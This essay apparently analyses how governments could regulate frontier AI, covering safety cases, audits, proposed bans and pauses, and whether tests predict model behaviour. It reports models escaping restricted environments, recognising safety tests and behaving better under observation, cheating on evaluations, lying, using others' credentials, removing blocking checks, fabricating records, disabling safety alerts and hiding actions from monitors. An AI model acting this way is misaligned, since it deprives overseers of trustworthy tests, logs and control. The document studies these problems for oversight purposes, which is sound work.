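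Britain has considerable skill in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities but little power to act on the results. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before and after release by agreement with their developers. The developers benefit from the institute's expertise, and the institute sees models that outsiders otherwise would not. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release.

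The UK government said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Separate regulators for data protection, communications, financial services and other fields now apply their own rules to AI. A single regulator could take responsibility for an escaped agent that falls outside those fields, though it would need the institute's testers or equally good ones of its own.

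### Safety cases

Britain has more experience with another instrument, the safety case, in which an operator must argue that its system is safe enough for a stated use. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required offshore operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Operators had to explain what could go wrong and why their precautions were good enough, and inspectors no longer relied mainly on a checklist.

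A safety case consists of a claim about what is safe and under which conditions, evidence from test results, records and designs, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four arguments a developer might make about an advanced model: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first two require the least insight into what the model is disposed to do, but the first becomes harder to make as models improve.

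In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. The most useful part of the proposal is that it applies during training. State laws on published reports apply mainly when a developer releases a model, but the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was internal. Models also gain abilities during training, so a safety case that was sound in the first month may no longer hold by the third.

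An example with invented figures shows how demanding such a case would be. A developer claims that no agent will leave the training environment undetected, because isolation will stop most attempts and monitoring will catch the rest. As evidence, it reports that isolation failed in 2 of 100 staged attempts and monitoring missed 5 of 100 staged escapes. If the two failures are unrelated, an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.02 × 0.05) of succeeding unnoticed.

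At that rate, a developer whose agents make 10,000 attempts during training should expect about 10 undetected escapes. The containment and monitoring failures may also be related. If whatever lets an agent out also hides it from the monitoring software, the chance per attempt could be as high as 2%, which would mean up to 200 undetected escapes. A reviewer who saw only two good test results could miss both problems. A safety case helps because the developer must state that the failures are unrelated, and the reviewer can then ask for evidence.

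More testing would help only up to a point. If a developer runs *n* independent tests without a failure, it can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 attempts succeed, it would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble what the agents really do. Removing the network connection altogether would often be an easier way to defend the claim.

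Someone other than the developer also has to be able to reject a safety case. If the developer approves its own, the case is little more than a better-organised framework. A state could give the decision to an existing office, but New York's Department of Financial Services mainly supervises banks and insurers, and the Illinois agency mainly handles emergencies. Britain's institute has people who could judge a safety case, but it has no authority to reject one.

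### Whether auditors would check behaviour or paperwork

Critics of audits doubt that anyone is ready to perform them. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) note in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois requires competent auditors but provides no licence, register or disciplinary board. Accounting firms can check whether a company follows its own written rules, but they would have to add expertise on advanced models. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they test models rather than companies' compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. Malackowski and Malackowski think the act rules out evaluators with such relationships, but it prohibits only a financial interest, so unpaid research cooperation may be acceptable.

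They answer that professions often form after the need for them appears. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894 because buyers could not rely on manufacturers' assurances, and the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 built an auditing profession around company accounts. Both writers co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would profit if a similar profession formed around AI. The precedents also give more reason to expect new institutions than reliable measurements. A laboratory can overload a cable and see whether it catches fire, but nobody has an equally dependable test of whether a model will evade control.

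Illinois checks whether developers keep the promises in their frameworks, but lets them promise little. Even a skilled auditor may therefore check the wrong thing. Suppose one developer promises to run 20 easy tests and runs all of them, while another promises 500 difficult tests and runs 480. A compliance audit would favour the first developer, although the second knows far more about its model.

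Safety cases can fail in the same way. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They missed dangers that a careful case would have revealed. The aircraft was well documented, and engineers understood it much better than anyone understands a language model.

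Checking paperwork can expose a developer that hides what it knows. Suppose a developer's internal records list 80 cases of lost control and it has published only 27, roughly the figures in California's complaint against OpenAI. An auditor who picks three cases at random from the full records has about a 96% chance of finding at least one that the developer left out. The auditor needs access to the full records and the freedom to choose the sample, but doesn't need a theory of how the model works. The Illinois act arguably provides both the access and the freedom, because it gives auditors all reasonably necessary material and forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

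An auditor who samples incident records will miss incidents that nobody recorded. An audit in the months before Anthropic discovered its agents' intrusions might have found complete records and no sign of a problem. To find such failures, someone has to examine the agents' raw activity or test the model independently, as outside evaluators do under the EU's Code. Illinois could move closer to independent testing without creating a new profession if its auditors repeated a random selection of the developer's safety tests and compared the results with the published ones.

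## The view that systems beyond human control should not be built

Repeating a developer's safety tests helps an auditor only if those tests can reveal the danger. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that no safe test can reveal the danger of one class of systems, and that governments should therefore forbid developers to build them. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell co-wrote the article, as did Hadfield, who, like Kolt, has also written about legal duties and registers for agents.

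Like the European rules, this view treats the tool assumption as a standard that systems must meet. They differ on what should happen when nobody can tell whether a system meets it. The EU's Code of Practice allows a developer to gather more evidence and try again, but Cohen and colleagues think that for some agents the necessary evidence cannot exist.

### Why tests might be dangerous or useless

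The class consists of long-term planning agents, which choose among plans according to how well each would serve a goal over a long period. The case against building very capable ones has four steps:

1. Developers train many agents by rewarding them. An agent that plans far enough ahead could collect more reward by taking control of whatever issues it, and by keeping people from interfering, than by doing its assigned work.
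2. Long-term planners trained in other ways have a similar incentive, because most distant goals are easier to reach if nobody can switch the agent off.
3. A very capable planner may recognise a test and behave well until it has a real opportunity to escape control. Passing the test then tells the testers little.
4. The testers could give the agent a real opportunity, but if it took the opportunity, the test itself would cause the harm.

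*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes the problem as AI systems "that cannot be safely tested".

The third step depends on whether tests can expose a dangerous agent. In an invented example, a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent would escape if it could. If a dangerous agent would pass every test, 300 clean results leave that chance at 10%, because a safe agent would produce the same results. But if a dangerous agent would fail one test in 100, 300 clean results reduce the chance to about 0.5%.

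Today's agents still fail tests. OpenAI held back one model in September 2026 because of what it found in internal testing. This is good evidence that tests are still useful, but it doesn't refute Cohen and colleagues, who limit their claim to "sufficiently capable" agents. A regulator might also have trouble noticing when agents become that capable, because they would stop failing tests.

Cohen and colleagues would bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and have the government strictly control the resources needed to build them. Developers would also have to report information such as their computing power and their most capable models to the regulator, which would judge whether these were enough to produce a forbidden agent. The regulator would decide before anyone had built the agent, so the decision would not depend on how the agent behaved in a test.

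### Less autonomy, or none

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people increase with the control that users cede to an agent. They oppose building agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and prefer semi-autonomous ones that leave people some control.

Whether an agent is fully autonomous in this sense depends partly on its surroundings. The OpenAI agents that later entered Hugging Face's systems were nominally semi-autonomous until the restrictions on them failed. A ban on designing fully autonomous agents would not have applied to them unless it also covered agents whose constraints are too weak to hold.

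Another option is to build capable systems that aren't agents, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in it. To keep it from becoming an agent, they would fix its training objective independently of real-world interactions, so that it could not score better by changing the world. They would also restrict it to counterfactual queries, which are questions about what would be true in a hypothetical situation.

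Such a system could help researchers to build more capable AI safely. It could also check the actions of agents. If an agent proposed to delete a database, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate exceeded, say, one in 10,000. The Scientist AI is still mostly a research programme, and its weakness is that a developer could easily turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop, as with any other model. Lawmakers would therefore still need a rule against doing so.

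### A ban, a pause and a slower pace

Public debate often conflates a ban, a conditional pause and a slower pace of development. Suppose a developer's next model might be able to evade the developer's monitoring software. Under a ban on that class of systems, the developer may not build the model, however much it spends on safeguards. Under a conditional pause, it must stop until it has shown that its safeguards work. If governments only slow the pace, it may continue now but must allow more time between models.

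Cohen and colleagues want a ban, while the Code of Practice requires a developer to pause only as long as its risks are unacceptable. The best-known statements of 2026 are mostly about the pace of development, although newspapers often reported them as calls to stop.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, is milder still. Its signatories asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They requested an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). By early August, the letter had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). OpenAI also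 endorsed it as a company, but placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives two reasons for wanting to slow AI development immediately. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors and so speed up their own development. The other is the Hugging Face intrusion. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

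Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
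- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would need government support to be lawful.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* distinguishes from a full endorsement of the plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not address models that escape during internal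 tests.

Amodei (2026) moved closer to a conditional pause in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wants a law that would let authorities block a model's training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The regulator could extend the wait.

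Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If each generation of models otherwise took 120 days to produce, a 14-day wait would slow progress by about 10% and a 90-day wait by about 43%. These are upper limits, because other work on the next model could continue during the wait.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed each capability threshold, which amounts to a series of conditional pauses.

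OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

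### What the companies did

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It is therefore no longer committed to pausing when a rival is close behind, which is when a pledge matters most because a company is most tempted to take risks.

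Several companies did stop some work later that year. Altman said the Hugging Face intrusion had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which it trains models by reward.

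OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and cut off internet access.

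OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had reportedly tried to deceive the company's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The launch came just before Anthropic's stock market debut (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*).

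Anthropic released two new models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. But it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027 at the earliest. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes CEO Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

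These decisions show that companies can stop training at short notice, even at some commercial cost. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop for long, because the September pause lasted 11 days and the company that had caused the problem decided when training would resume.

Embedded evaluators could make such decisions easier to check. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have stopped short of full employee-like access, partly to protect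 their intellectual property. He also asks how Anthropic would discover that AI cannot be built safely, since Amodei promises to stop in that case but gives no test for it.

### The case against stopping

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for the whole industry to slow down and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. But one company's caution does little if the danger comes from a less careful competitor.

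Rivalry is a serious objection to stopping alone, because companies and countries may face a prisoner's dilemma over slowing down. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down somewhat, provided it keeps advanced chips from China. But withholding chips makes an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The two governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though this is far less than a limit on training.

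Delaying advanced AI can also lead to preventable deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a one-year delay would lead to a million deaths. But if the delay also reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by one in 1,000, it would save 8 million lives on average. A reduction of one in 8,000 would be enough to break even. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the case for delay depends largely on whether researchers would use the year well. A ban on long-term planning agents would do less harm than a general halt, because medical researchers could still use systems that predict protein structures or answer questions.

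It is harder to define which systems to forbid. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that the amount of computation is a poor guide to an agent's danger, because some abilities come from computation used after training. For example, a model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If software can recognise the correct answer, the developer has a much more capable system without any further training. Osogami would regulate agents by how autonomously they operate. Autonomy is closer to the actual risk, but it is harder for an inspector to measure than the number of chips.

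American lawmakers have adopted none of these limits. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled but could advance once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The White House might still resist a bill.

### What a ban would require people to observe

A ban would avoid the hardest kind of observation, which is determining what a model intends or whether it is pretending to be safe. Inspectors would instead need to know who has large numbers of advanced chips, what those chips are running and what the developer plans to build. A large data centre is difficult to hide, employees can report violations, and embedded evaluators could compare a company's declarations with its training records. Nuclear inspectors track enriched uranium in a similar way.

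The regulator would still have to decide which planned agents were "sufficiently capable". It could estimate this from smaller models and the developer's resources, but a cautious estimate would forbid some harmless systems and a lenient one would allow some dangerous ones. Testing the finished agent would bring back the problem the ban was meant to avoid.

Inspectors would also have to look beyond the largest training runs, because a developer can turn a model with published weights into an agent by adding tools and a planning loop. This takes far less hardware and might go unnoticed. A ban on dangerous agents would therefore have to restrict access to some models before their developers release them, even though those models are not yet agents.

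## Whether tests and records show how an advanced model will behave

Regulators crash a few cars to learn how well thousands of others will protect their passengers. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, explain that this works because a causal theory connects the test to crashes on the road. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should also withstand one at 30 km/h, in which it stops less abruptly.

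Stanovsky and colleagues argue that nobody has such a theory for deep learning, the method behind today's language models. In training, a network can pick up any pattern that improves its answers, including accidental ones. Some models, for example, tended to answer "yes" to any question containing the words "Do you see a". Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator who tests whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests from children. By chance, all the dangerous requests in the test contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A toy that refuses whenever it detects "help" passes the test but may still give bomb-making instructions to a child who doesn't use the word.

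The regulator could add harmless requests that contain "help", but it cannot list every accidental pattern in advance. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently know whether results on a test set of any size indicate how a model will behave. If they are right, the testing duties in most AI laws achieve little.

### Drug trials without a mechanism

Even car safety does not meet this standard. American cars had to pass high-speed crash tests, yet their airbags killed more than 290 people, many of them children, in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. The theory that slower crashes are safer did not account for the force of the airbag.

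Medicines are a better counterexample. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that doctors often set doses by body weight, which assumes a causal link between weight and effect, and they concede that some side effects remain unexplained. But people took aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. A drug trial can work without such an explanation because researchers assign the drug at random and the patients resemble those who will take it later.

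Stanovsky and colleagues also discuss thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. American regulators responded in the 1960s by demanding more rigorous trials. These protected patients long before researchers identified the main protein through which the drug harms embryos, in 2010.

A representative sample can largely replace a causal theory in predicting how a model will behave. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, treats every evaluation as a prediction, which is useful only if the result also holds outside the test. He warns that this is hard to ensure for general-purpose systems because users can combine tasks in so many ways. If requests vary in six respects, with ten options for each, there are a million combinations. But a tester who draws requests at random from real use does not need to try them all, just as a pollster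 does not need to interview every voter.

The comparison with medicines fails for a different reason. A pill dissolves the same way whether or not a researcher is counting side effects, but the text a language model works from may reveal that somebody is testing it.

### What a clean set of tests proves

If a model fails on a share *p* of real tasks, its chance of passing all *n* independent and representative tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% when *p* exceeds 3/*n*, which is the limit used in the safety-case example. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on less than 0.3% of real tasks.

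Now suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. The tests it recognises then reveal nothing about its behaviour elsewhere, and only the others count:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that count, out of 1,000 | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 50 | about 6% |
| 99% | 10 | about 26% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

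At 95% recognition, the developer would need 20,000 clean tests to get back to 0.3%. These figures are limits, so the true rate may be much lower. They also depend on several assumptions:

- The tests come from the same mix of tasks as real use. A thousand school essays reveal little about an agent that manages bank accounts.
- The tests are independent. Twenty versions of one scenario may be worth little more than a single test.
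- The grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles.
- The released system has the same tools, instructions and safeguards as the one the developer tested.
- The model never mistakes real use for a test. If it does so 20% of the time and then behaves well, the 6% limit falls to 4.8%.

Few models behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test, as the calculation assumes. If recognition only makes a failure five times less likely, each recognised test counts as a fifth of an unrecognised one. At 95% recognition, the 1,000 tests count as 240 unrecognised tests (50 + 950/5), and the limit is about 1.3%. A regulator therefore needs to know how often the model recognises a test and how much that changes its behaviour.

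### How often models recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each closed-source family the newest model did best.

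These scores are not directly comparable with the 95% in the example. A model can recognise nearly every test by calling nearly everything a test, and the models in this study labelled many real conversations as tests. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so if the models answered honestly, the scores probably overstate what a model notices unprompted.

Models sometimes bring up, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI examines part of the training of its o3 model, before any safety training. In tests of whether the model behaved as intended, the share of samples in which it wrote about being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over that part of training, although nobody had trained it on tests of that kind. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability.

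*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that two models from outside OpenAI, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect safety tests. Anthropic looked for test awareness in the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2. It found signs that this awareness had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. For three earlier Claude models, the figures were between 32% and 36%.

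cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap, because without that number nobody can work out how many tests the audit was worth. Anthropic nevertheless rates the risk of misalignment as low. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, but he thinks such ratings ultimately come down to "vibes".

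### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether tests show how an advanced model will behave. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues. Only five of the models had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point between apparent tests and apparent real use. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's behaviour changes little when it writes that it is in a test.

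The newest models may change their behaviour more when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards) a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days on a single task and calls it very tentative. Still, a fivefold drop is large enough to matter, and it is the size of effect that turned 1,000 tests into 240.

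Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

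The models often misidentified the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen tested only six models and matched tests to real cases only roughly. But their result shows that a regulator cannot correct for models recognising tests simply by assuming that they behave worse in real use.

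At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Based on eight experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes more modestly that safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

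### Three readings for one model

A model can undermine a test by cheating as well as by recognizing it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software, for example by exploiting faults in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

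The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | METR's tasks are too short for a reliable figure |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model works within the rules, while counting it as success comes closer to measuring what the model might achieve if nobody enforced the rules. A law that set a limit of, say, 100 hours would have to specify which reading applies.

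METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Other evidence can therefore make up for a poor measurement, but here OpenAI supplied much of that evidence and had the legal right to review METR's report. METR says the review concerned confidentiality and did not change its conclusions.

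METR was somewhat reassured by Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could therefore mean either that developers have fixed the problem or that they can no longer see it. METR says that finding out which is true requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

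### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour to forecast how the model would behave after release. Once it was released, they compared their forecasts with what it did in real conversations.

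Across 60 comparisons, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. The models showed signs of recognising that they were being tested about as rarely in these tests as in real use. The method predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour became much more or less common, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests. Williams and colleagues made these forecasts without a causal theory of the model, which is strong evidence against the claim that test results cannot predict behaviour.

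For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing would change worked about as well overall as the forecasts. One kind of cheating also occurred at about 21 times the forecast rate, with 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 1.7. The main study covered single replies in ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about an agent that works for hours with other software. Infobae notes that OpenAI's simulated tools can also give inconsistent answers, showing the model that it is being tested.

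Williams and colleagues set out to detect new misbehaviour that occurs in about 0.003% of cases. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out misbehaviour more common than that requires about 100,000 representative tests in which none appears. A company with millions of conversations can run that many tests, but an outside auditor usually cannot. Forecasts based on public collections of conversations were weaker but still useful.

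Ordinary conversations contain few opportunities for a model to cause a catastrophe, so researchers have to simulate such opportunities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 models on harmful motives, dangerous abilities and skill at avoiding monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, on the theory that a model needs all three to escape control. For example, a model that scored 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 would get 0.04.

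Huang and colleagues compared the combined score with how often each model failed in 400 simulated cases. The correlation across models was 0.84, so the score accounts for about 70% of the differences between their average failure rates. Across individual models and scenarios, the correlation was only 0.57, so the score accounts for only a third of the differences within particular scenarios. The score may help a regulator decide which models to examine first. But the failures also happened in simulations, so the study shows that some tests predict results on other tests, but not whether they predict how models behave in real use.

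### Reading a model's reasoning and internal states

An inspector who could see why a model behaved well would depend less on the test being realistic. The easiest place to look is the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train its models against this text, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions.

The chain of thought is still incomplete evidence. In one test of o3, OpenAI found that reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between a late stage of training and release, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or had just stopped writing about oversight. Some ordinary words had also taken on new meanings during training, which researchers noticed only by reading many samples by hand.

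According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Better behaviour is the most obvious explanation, but poorer detection could also contribute. In a hypothetical case where monitoring caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. OpenAI's monitors examine actions as well as reasoning, so any actual drop in detection is probably smaller than in this example.

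Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry mainly that other companies will extend a design used in Astra until people cannot read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard. A legal minimum for readability would go further than the EU's Code of Practice, which asks developers only to report a loss of readability.

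Interpretability researchers study a network's internal calculations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier trained on the internal states of six models could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six. An inspector can therefore look for signs that a model recognizes a test even when it writes nothing about it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2.

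*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted the model's internal states during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. If this worked reliably on commercial models, testers could recover much of the information they lose when a model recognises a test. But Hua and colleagues had created the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for.

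Interpretability also requires access to a model's internal states, which outsiders generally cannot examine in closed models. Li and colleagues therefore designed their benchmark to work without that access. Many conclusions from these methods also depend on other models. In Anthropic's audit, one AI system investigated each transcript and another scored it, so the 43% figure is only as reliable as those two systems.

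### Action logs and monitoring in use

A log of an agent's actions is much easier to interpret than the agent's internal states. An inspector can check the agent's account against the log without understanding how the network works. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user.

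The log has to be kept where the agent can't change or disable it. In one internal case, an OpenAI agent turned off safety alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send messages applied to them. A separate computer that records every command would have kept the evidence, however the agent interpreted the instruction.

Enough logs of an agent's past behavior can support a forecast. If an agent completes 100,000 real tasks without a serious failure, the 3/*n* rule puts its failure rate on similar tasks below 0.003%, with 95% confidence. Testers don't have to simulate real use, because the logs come from it. The forecast still fails if the tasks change or if the agent behaves well only because somebody is monitoring it.

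OpenAI now monitors all the work that Astra does with tools for outside customers. This covers far more situations than any set of tests, and each failure it detects can become a new test. But the agent is already acting on the world, so monitoring prevents harm only if somebody notices the problem in time.

### The Volkswagen precedent

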